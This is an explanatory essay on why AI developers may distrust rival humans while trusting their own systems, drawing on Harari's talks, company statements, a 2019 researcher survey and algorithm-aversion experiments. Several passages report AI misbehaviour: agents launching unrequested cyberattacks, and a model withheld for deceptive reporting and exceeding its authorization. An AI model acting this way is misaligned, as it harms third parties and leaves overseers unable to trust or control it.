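# Why AI builders may trust their own systems more than rival humans

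## What does it mean to trust one's own AI more than a rival?

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a short talk he gave in Beijing on 24 March 2025, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said he keeps meeting leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) development who do not trust their human competitors to slow down but do trust the AI systems they are building. He calls this a paradox of trust.

A handful of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, are racing to build stronger systems. Some aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system could do great good or great harm, and a company that worries about the harm still has to decide whether to wait for the others.

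Harari told the Beijing audience that he routinely asks the AI developers he meets two questions. He first asks why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them, he said, agree that the dangers are big and that it would be best to go carefully and invest more in safety. But they say that if they slowed down and their competitors did not, the most ruthless people would win the race and dominate the world. He then asks whether they think they could trust the superintelligent AIs they are developing, and the same people assure him that they could.

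All of this evidence comes from conversations that Harari paraphrases, without naming the people he spoke to or saying how many there were. *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, the Keio University X Dignity Center's account of his talk in Tokyo eight days earlier, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu as examples of where such people work. The strength of the claim also varies. In the Keio account, "some people" say that they cannot slow down; in Beijing it was almost all of them; in an interview with Morning Calm (2025), Korean Air's magazine, they say so "without fail". Translation and editing may explain part of that, but it is impossible to tell from these accounts how common the pair of attitudes is. Builders' own public statements are better evidence on that point. A yes to the question about superintelligence is also ambiguous. It could mean that the system will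 have good aims, that engineers will keep it in check whatever its aims, or only that the speaker believes in the project.

### Harari's case against trusting the machines

Harari starts from people's experience with one another. Over thousands of years, they have learned a good deal about human psychology, including the craving for power and the forces that hold it in check. They have also become better at trusting strangers. Harari says that a hundred thousand years ago, humans lived in bands of a few dozen and could trust nobody outside the band. China alone now has 1.4 billion citizens, and people often rely on strangers to grow their food and invent the medicines that protect them.

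People have almost no such experience with AI. Today's systems are the first prototypes, and even these, he says, can lie, manipulate and adopt goals that their developers did not foresee. Nobody knows what will happen when millions of superintelligent agents deal with millions of people, and how the agents would deal with one another is even harder to predict.

Harari argues that builders' ability to design their systems to be safe guarantees little about how those systems will behave later. By his definition, an AI learns and decides by itself, so it can also change away from its design. A coffee machine that makes an espresso at the press of a button is only automated. It would be AI if it watched its owner for weeks, had the espresso ready before anyone asked, and offered a drink of its own invention the next day. He compares the situation to news that highly intelligent aliens will land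 on Earth by 2030. They might help to cure cancer, but most people would see the danger in staking the future on their goodwill.

These steps are not equally strong. Long experience of humans makes them more predictable, but not necessarily more trustworthy. Those thousands of years include many broken treaties, which a builder could cite as a reason to expect a rival to cheat. The lack of experience with AI is a stronger point, because it bears directly on how anyone could know that a superintelligent system is safe. The step from "can learn" to "can change radically" is weaker. Developers can freeze a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a frozen model does not rewrite itself, though it may still act in unforeseen ways in untested situations. Finally, a builder would point out that no one on Earth has trained the aliens or tested them in thousands of situations before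 they land, as developers can do with an AI.

In Beijing, Harari concluded that people who despair of trusting other humans but hope to trust AIs "may be making a very big mistake". Two days later he called the attitude "extremely scary", according to Peking University's *Boom or doom* (2025). He proposes building more trust between humans before anyone builds superintelligence.

### Trust, reliance, control and calibration

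The people Harari questioned may have meant different things by "trust" in their two answers. From here on, trust means the willingness to be exposed to harm from another party because one expects it to behave well. Parents who leave a child with a new babysitter for the evening trust the babysitter in this sense. This is close to the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which trust researchers cite more than any other. The full definition adds that the willingness holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party", a condition that matters a good deal for AI. Parents who watch the whole evening on a camera, ready to drive home, are relying on monitoring and their ability to step in as well as trust.

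Relying on a system means acting on its output or leaving it a task, regardless of how one feels about it. A driver who complains about a navigation app but follows its directions still relies on it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people work with automated machinery, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, because trust is only one influence on what people do. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to engage it. People may also rely on advice from a source they say they trust less. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones, but shifted their judgments about as much on the advice of either. So a company that hands much of its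 programming to its own model has shown that it relies on the model, but not necessarily that its staff trust it.

Control is the ability to notice what another party is doing and to correct or stop it. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has control of the car even when the pupil drives badly, so the instructor needs little trust in the pupil. Many people worry that advanced AI could lead to loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system.

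Calibration is the match between how confident someone says they are and how often they turn out to be right. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on seven out of ten of the days they gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Lee and See use the word in a related sense, for the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do, and they call an excess of trust overtrust. In one of their cases, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew had control in the sense just given, or at least the means of it, but did not use it because nobody thought there was anything to correct. Overtrust can make a working off switch useless in the same way.

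Checking whether a person's confidence is well calibrated requires a series of past cases. No such cases exist for superintelligence, so builders' record with earlier systems has to serve as a substitute.

Most of this research concerns pilots, ship's officers, factory operators and members of the public, who use machines that other people built. The definitions also fit AI developers, but the findings apply less well to them, because a builder can inspect and change the machine and has far more at stake in it. That stake may affect how much builders trust their own systems. Everett and colleagues argue that trust in AI is partly "strategically motivated", and cite evidence that people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gain from it. From such experiments one can guess the direction in which a stake in a system biases its owner's judgment, but not how strongly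 it biases an engineer who has spent years on a model.

### Competence and intentions

Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). A mechanic, for example, may be skilled but overcharge customers, or be honest but bad at repairs. For AI, Everett and colleagues use a simpler division between performance trust, the expectation that a system will do its job reliably and well, and moral trust, the expectation that it will be ethical and sincere. A system can merit one kind of trust without the other, as when it is highly capable but deceptive.

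In the answers that Harari reports, AI builders distrust their rivals' intentions. None of them calls their rivals incompetent, and a rival who could not build superintelligence would give them no reason to hurry. Trust in one's own AI is more mixed. Passing every programming test is a reason to trust a model's competence, but not its alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend. Everett and colleagues stress that greater intelligence in an AI does not guarantee better morals. Since a superintelligent system would be competent by definition, Harari's question about trusting one is almost entirely about its aims.

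The builders' answer also reflects some self-confidence. Anyone who expects a future system to have the right aims also expects a particular team to be able to instill them, and to notice if it has failed. Lee and See warn against confusing the effect of trust in a machine with the effect of an operator's self-confidence. The two are harder to separate for a builder, because the machine is the builder's own work.

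Some philosophers would reject the comparison between trusting an AI and trusting a rival, because they think people can trust only someone who can bear goodwill or answer to a commitment. Machines can do neither, they argue, so people can only rely on them. On that view, a builder who distrusts competitors but relies on an AI is no odder than a householder who distrusts the neighbors but relies on a lock. Everett and colleagues answer that people do treat AI as something they can trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Harari would object to the comparison with a lock, because a lock has no goals and he thinks AI systems are agents.

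The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *AI and Trust* (2023) that AIs have no agency and that the real question is whether to trust the companies that control them, though he allowed that this might not stay true forever. He also distinguished between trusting a friend's intentions, as when asking the friend to take a package across town, and trusting a predictable service such as the post office. Postal customers don't think about the mail carrier's motives, because laws and security technologies make the service reliable. A builder might claim to trust its AI in this second way, but it could trust a rival in the same way if laws and inspections made the rival's restraint predictable, without thinking any better of the rival's character.

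### Why both attitudes can be held at once

Everett and colleagues suggest replacing "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?", and trust in rivals needs the same specificity. Builders who trust their own AI more than a rival expect the AI to behave safely but doubt that the rival would slow down if they did. These judgments are about different parties and different tasks, so holding both is consistent. A builder could put the chance that the rival slows down at 10 percent and the chance that its own system stays safe at 95 percent.

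A builder can also inspect, retrain and switch off its own AI, but it cannot read a rival's plans or reverse a rival's decisions. Part of what builders call trust in their AI may therefore be confidence in their control over it, and it is reasonable for them to require less goodwill from a system they can stop.

The hard question is how long that control would last. Harari's remarks on it are not quite consistent. He told Morning Calm that people who think they can control AI fundamentally misunderstand it, yet in Beijing he said that humans can control it if they act together. In London in October 2026 he said that people are still in control and can remain so if they decide well, but that he knows of no case in history or evolution in which a less intelligent entity controlled a more intelligent one. "Chickens don't control humans", he said in the conversation printed as The Nerve's *Yuval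 Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). The comparison is weak proof, because chickens did not design or train humans. Still, a builder who can correct today's models needs further reasons to believe that they could correct a system more intelligent than its makers.

The two attitudes are consistent but not independent, which makes Harari's report more awkward for the builders than the word "paradox" suggests. By his account, they concede that it would be best to take more care and invest more in safety, and that distrust of competitors prevents this. They are therefore rushing to build the same systems they say they can trust, and the more their distrust makes them rush, the less reason they have to trust those systems.

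The distrust is justified only if the rival would probably keep going when the builder slowed down, and no workable agreement or inspection could change that. The builder also needs some reason to think it is less ruthless than the rival. If people at OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu all believe that someone more ruthless will win unless they hurry, at least one of the four companies is wrong about who that is.

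For a builder to have good reason to trust its own AI more than a rival, inspection would have to reveal the tendencies that matter, and retraining would have to remove them rather than teach the system to hide them. Someone would have to recognize when the system needed to be shut down, and the off switch would have to work then. These methods would have to work on systems more capable than any yet tested, at the pace the race imposes. Even then, whether it was wise to race would depend on how bad each kind of failure would be. The builder would also have to judge the AI and the rival by the same standard of evidence. If it distrusts a rival because nobody can see what the rival would do once the stakes were high enough, it has to consider that nobody has seen what a superintelligent system would do then either.

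## Do AI builders in fact show this pattern?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began partly because its founders did not want Google to build advanced AI first. Elon Musk, one of the founders, later sued the company, and some of their private emails became public through the lawsuit. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and make safety a first-class requirement.

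By September 2017 the founders were worried about one another as well. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what people can. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create one. For the same reason, they objected to a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

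Lawyers chose which emails to release, but the founders wrote them in private, so it is hard to dismiss the fear in them as publicity. The founders clearly distrusted their rivals. The emails are weaker evidence of whether they trusted AI, but the AGI dictatorship they feared depended on the AGI doing what Hassabis or Musk told it to. Anyone who thought such a system was beyond human control would worry less about who owned it than about whether anyone built it. A builder who fears that a rival's AI will obey the rival, rather than nobody, is assuming that alignment works for the rival as well as for the builder.

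### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported a pause in AI development, but only if well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab or company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither position committed a company to slowing down alone.

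In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

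This is very close to what developers told Harari about their competitors, but the signers did not say that they trusted their own systems. They warned of a real risk that the AI they and their colleagues are building would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the dangers might not keep up with development.

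By mid-September, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatories and a supportive comment from Sutskever, who had already left OpenAI. He thought the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. The signatures cannot show what a typical employee thinks, because worried people had more reason to sign. Someone who trusted their own employer and wanted to slow everyone else down could also have signed sincerely.

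On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. The essay suggests that he does not simply trust his own company's AI.

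Amodei's distrust of rivals was also conditional. In an earlier essay he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. Now he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic would permanently host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, whether or not other companies did the same. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, so rivals would not have to take one another's word for it. He still feared that staying out of AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, and he presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

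*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk, who now runs xAI, backed the call the same day. Leaders at Google agreed within 24 hours, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Hassabis had already publicly supported the ability to slow down, according to a Google colleague who signed the July statement. So the men who had feared one another in 2017 now agreed, at least in public, that they were all going too fast.

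However, the companies give up little by agreeing. Martin thinks they see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

OpenAI produced more convincing evidence on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), one concerned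 staying within what the model was authorized to do, and the other concerned reporting its actions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for this decision and for recent pauses in developing other models, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide.

A builder can therefore distrust its own system enough to give up a launch without waiting for its rivals. This counts against the idea that builders trust whatever they make, but it does not show that they lack trust in themselves. OpenAI held the model back because it believed its own tests, and people who have caught one bad model may feel surer that they would catch the next. The sacrifice was also limited. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and withholding one product is much easier than halting research while competitors continue theirs.

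### Amodei's argument from good choices

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explains why a person who thinks AI is dangerous might build it anyway. He argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. When he entered the field, he recalls, people sometimes compared building AI to rolling dice, with a fixed probability of disaster, and he disagreed. Whether developers lose control of a model, for example, depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Nobody can reduce the risks to zero, he writes, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small."

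Amodei derives Anthropic's strategy from this and calls it a race to the top. The company develops safer methods and publishes them, and rivals adopt them, partly to compete for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that it works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

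The risk almost certainly depends on people's choices, but there may be no choice open to them that would make it very small. A climber's chance of surviving a mountain depends on the route, the equipment and the decision to turn back, yet on some mountains in some weather every way up is deadly. Amodei's argument also requires that methods good enough for very capable AI exist or will exist in time, and that companies in a race will use them. He offers some support in his September essay, where he calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into what can go wrong and says that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. But the low risk would then depend on time that the industry has not yet agreed to take.

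Amodei, then, mainly trusts people who build AI carefully, and he counts his own company among them. He founded Anthropic on the theory that the overall risk would be lower with it than without it, which is also a judgment about the other companies. He comes closest to the attitude Harari describes when he looks to AI for protection from other people. He says that AI systems, pointed in the right direction, are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

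He gives three reasons for not stopping or pausing AI development altogether: authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. After the third, he adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Amodei says Anthropic would stop building AI if it concluded that nobody could make it safe. If he means this literally, the company would stop even though authoritarian states might carry on regardless. On that reading, his decision to build depends on his belief that safe AI is possible. Competition can explain why someone with that belief is in a hurry, but it could not justify continuing without it. The developers Harari describes, by contrast, cited competition first and mentioned their trust in AI only when he asked about it.

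It is hard to know how much the promise is worth, because Amodei names no test result or level of risk in that sentence that would change the company's mind. The belief is also easy to keep, because a person who thinks outcomes depend on choices can blame a disaster on one company's bad choices and still think safe AI is possible. A promise to stop training any model that Anthropic could not show was safe would be much easier to check. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to that kind of judgment about a particular model, though it concerned release rather than training.

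Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei "has to take this position", Mowshowitz writes, since nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right about that, the race to the top is not worth pursuing, because it also encourages other companies to race to superintelligence.

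Amodei says he held this belief before he founded Anthropic, and it could be true even though it is convenient for him. But outsiders can learn less from hearing him say it, because someone who runs a company that makes sense only if AI can be made safe would probably say that it can, whether the risk was small or large.

### Builders who are bluffing, and builders who are not afraid

Some critics doubt that the builders' alarm is sincere. When Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told *Scientific American* that he didn't think the call was genuine and that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed ("Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced").

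David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, made a more specific charge in September. He replied to Amodei and Altman that they were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). They should stop pretending, he wrote, that the government must suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he added, people would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture", according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that its author says Claude mostly wrote.

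Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. A slowdown negotiated by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both raised this danger, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

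If Sacks is right, builders' statements about danger are partly a business tactic and are weak evidence of whether they trust AI. Some evidence fits his charge. Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, and a large company can absorb the cost of audits more easily than a start-up can. Yet the columnist in The Patriot Post, who sides with Sacks, accepts that talks between competitors about how fast each will move would raise a real antitrust problem. Mowshowitz reports that in November Amodei also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm and said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. It would be odd for someone who wants regulation to protect his company to ask for these things. OpenAI also had no obvious commercial reason to announce that its newest model was more deceptive than the previous one.

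The motives may well be mixed. Olson reports that Gavin Baker, a technology investor who does not want a few people in control of intelligence, said Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would also be good for Amodei's business in the long run. Outsiders cannot separate sincerity from business interest by reading essays, so what companies give up is better evidence of their beliefs than anything they publish.

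Some prominent builders don't share the alarm. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sees current models as powerful tools but has compared their intelligence to a cat's. He has argued that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence, and has clashed with researchers who fear for humanity's survival, according to To Vima. Builders with these views face no paradox, because they see no great danger in pressing ahead. But their calm depends on a forecast that AI will stay limited, which is no reason to trust it if it becomes highly capable. An OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement wrote that AI was already performing superhuman feats of software engineering and making breakthroughs in mathematics.

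### Whom AI researchers trusted in 2019

Everyone quoted so far chose to speak up or was prominent enough for a reporter to ask. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked a much wider group the same questions. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of them answered at least part of the survey.

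Each respondent saw five organizations drawn at random from a longer list. They rated how much they would trust each one to act in the public's best interests if it were in a position to shape advanced AI strongly. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) through 1 ("not too much") and 2 ("a fair amount") to 3 (a great deal). The table gives average scores for all the researchers who rated each organization, and for those who took their first degree in the United States or in China.

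| Organization | All researchers | First degree in US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| International research bodies such as CERN | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.09 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.85 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.81 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
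| US government | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| US military | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Chinese military | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.01 |

The two military scores in the "all researchers" column come only from people working in the United States. Each score in the last two columns is based on 12 to 32 people, so small differences there mean little.

Researchers with American degrees trusted Western technology companies more than Chinese ones by about 0.7 points, while those with Chinese degrees did so by only about 0.3. Researchers with Chinese degrees also trusted the Chinese government and military more than the American ones, though the groups were so small that these gaps could be chance. Those with American degrees favored the American government over China's by a far larger margin. Trust did not depend only on nationality, since Facebook scored 0.58 overall,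 about the same as the Chinese company Alibaba.

The respondents trusted international bodies a good deal more than any company, and far more than the American public did, which rated its trust in the United Nations at 1.06. They rated the risks of competition between the United States and China as the least important of 13 problems for companies and governments to manage, at 1.77 out of 3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain this low rating, because respondents may have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could manage them.

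The survey is dated and tests only part of Harari's claim. The respondents were mostly academics, and they answered three years before ChatGPT appeared. They were asked about their trust in organizations, not AI systems. The question was also whether an organization would serve the public, whereas a builder in a race wants to know whether a rival would slow down. Industry researchers trusted companies no more than academics did. If anything, they rated OpenAI lower, at 1.21 against the academics' 1.55, but only 19 industry researchers rated it. These averages can't show whether Google's researchers trusted Google more than Microsoft.

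To find out, someone would have to ask employees of several AI companies how safe they expect their own company's systems and each competitor's to be. It is unclear whether anyone has done so. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. Its questions are about how people raise safety concerns and what stops them, and AIWI promises not to compare or rank the companies.

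### The version of the claim that survives

The builders' distrust of one another is well documented, from the emails of 2015 to the statements of 2026. They mostly doubt that others would follow if one company held back on its own. Leaders of the main American companies say they would accept a common limit, and Amodei thinks inspection could make one credible. He distrusts authoritarian governments more deeply, though he wants democratic governments to try to negotiate with them as well.

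The other half of Harari's report, that builders trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, has much less support. In public, many of the most prominent builders say they could lose control of it. Harari's conversations were private and took place before the events that alarmed these builders, so the people he met may have been franker with him or may since have changed their minds. The public record does show that builders trust their own judgment and methods, and trust a particular system only as far as those methods support it. Amodei believes that careful developers can make AI safe if they have enough time, and that the world is better off with his company among them. OpenAI uses its own tests to decide which models to hold back.

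That attitude is more reasonable than faith in a machine, but it is a weaker argument for racing. If the danger depends on the choices of everyone who builds AI, one company's good choices cannot make up for a competitor's bad ones, and by moving fast the company may push the competitor into making them.

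## When do people prefer a machine's judgment to a person's?

If most people trusted machines more than they trusted one another, builders' confidence in their own AI would need no special explanation. Psychologists long assumed that people trust machines less. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared formulas' and human judges' predictions of such things as students' grades and parole violations. The formulas did better, but the experts who heard about it were skeptical. Psychologists came to accept that most people shared this distrust, although decades passed before anyone tested whether they did, as Logg, Minson and Moore recount in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019).

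In tests, people often prefer a machine's judgment to a stranger's. Many abandon the machine after seeing it make mistakes, but many will use it despite its mistakes if they can change its answers. Builders see more of a system's mistakes than ordinary users do, which could make them trust it less, but they also have far more power to change it, which could make them trust it more.

In most of this research, an algorithm is a formula or fixed procedure for making a forecast. It is usually a simple statistical model, very different from ChatGPT.

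### How the experiments work

Participants estimate something that has a known answer, such as a student's exam result or the weight of a man in a photograph, and they usually earn a small bonus for accuracy. In one version of the experiment, they choose whether their bonus will depend on the algorithm's forecasts or on a person's, which may be their own or a stranger's.

In the other version, participants make an estimate, receive advice and then revise the estimate if they want to. Researchers often give everyone the same advice and tell some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Any difference in the response must then come from what participants believe about the source. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

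weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice that he weighed 163 pounds. Each person was scored on how far they moved toward the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm averaged 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people averaged 0.30. For someone who first guessed 143 pounds, a score of 0.45 means raising the guess to 152, and a score of 0.30 means raising it to 149. The man weighed 164 pounds, so following the advice more closely made people more accurate.

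When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, it is generally best to average it with your own estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give it only 0.30 to 0.35 because they trust their own first guess too much. A participant who rejects an algorithm in favor of their own forecast may therefore have no particular distrust of algorithms. Lee and See raised the same problem about operators, whose self-confidence is easy to mistake for distrust of the machine.

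Both versions measure reliance. Some researchers also ask participants how confident they are in each source. This is closer to measuring trust, but only in the sense of expecting accurate answers.

### After people see the machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of what happens when people watch an algorithm at work. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted the applicant's later rank among classmates on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same facts.

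Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants.

Another of the studies repeated the test online with 1,036 people, who predicted where American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The table shows how many people chose the model in these two studies, using counts from *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, two reanalyses of the researchers' data.

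| What participants had seen | Chose the model: business students | Chose the model: airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

In the first study, 64 percent of people who had not seen the model at work were willing to bet on it, compared with 24 percent of those who had. In the second study, the figures were 57 and 43 percent. People did not similarly lose faith in their own forecasts after seeing their own mistakes, although those mistakes were larger. In the business school task, the model's average error was about 22 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 27 for the participants. In the airline task, its error was roughly half theirs.

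Dietvorst and colleagues define algorithm aversion as preferring human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both human and model forecasts, and 83 percent saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

Pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain people's reluctance to rely on the model. In the last study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. But they were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than participants in the first study were to bet on it against themselves. The confidence ratings show a similar partiality toward oneself, since seeing a human's errors significantly lowered confidence in that human only in the study where the human was someone else.

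The model's smaller errors may do more damage partly because people expect too much of it. Participants in the airline study who had seen no forecasts thought the model would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could place only 6. Participants also thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect a model to keep making errors that a person would learn to avoid.

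Both clues suggest that seeing a system fail would reduce builders' trust less than these studies predict. Taken at face value, the studies imply that builders should trust their systems less than users do, because builders see them fail every working day. But a developer who has read thousands of bad outputs does not expect perfection and has less reason to feel let down. Developers also know that further training may remove a fault, whereas nobody in the experiment could have the model fixed.

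Participants had to choose between one fixed model and a human, but a builder can also give up on one version and invest in the next, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A builder can therefore lose confidence in a particular model because of its mistakes and still trust the project as a whole.

### When people can change the machine's answer

The same researchers then tried to overcome the aversion by letting people change the model's forecasts, which is the closest these experiments come to a builder's control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high school students' results on a mathematics test, again on a scale from 1 to 100. They told everyone in advance that the model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 places on average. When people had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or only their own, 32 percent chose the model.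 When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 places, 76 percent chose it. When they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent chose it.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47 percent chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 places, 71, 71 and 68 percent chose it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An adjustment of 2 places can correct very little of a typical error of 17.5 places. People seemed to want some control over the forecast, but cared much less about how much they had.

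This control did not always help them. In the airline task, reported in an earlier draft of Dietvorst and colleagues' *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, use of the model rose from 47 percent to 77 percent when people could overrule half of its forecasts. Their accuracy did not improve, partly because some made large changes that worsened the forecasts. Those who could make only small adjustments did better.

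Control may also make people more forgiving after a model fails, which is the possibility most relevant to builders. In the third study of the published paper, researchers assigned 818 people a method for a first round of ten forecasts. Some had to accept the model's forecasts and others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how large the errors had been and chose a method for a second round. More than 80 percent of every group chose to use the model in some way, mostly with adjustments. Among those who had been able to adjust the forecasts in the first round, 30 percent were willing to accept them unchanged in the second, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. This first group also rated the model more highly relative to themselves.

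Dietvorst and colleagues point out a flaw in that last comparison. People without control made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never learned how poor their forecasts would have been. The draft also reported that people with control lost less confidence in their method when they learned of its errors, but the published version leaves this out of its main text. Participants had also read about two other methods by the time they gave their second rating, so it was unclear whether the errors or the other methods had changed their minds. It therefore remains uncertain whether control makes people forgive a machine, but control clearly makes them more willing to use one they know is imperfect.

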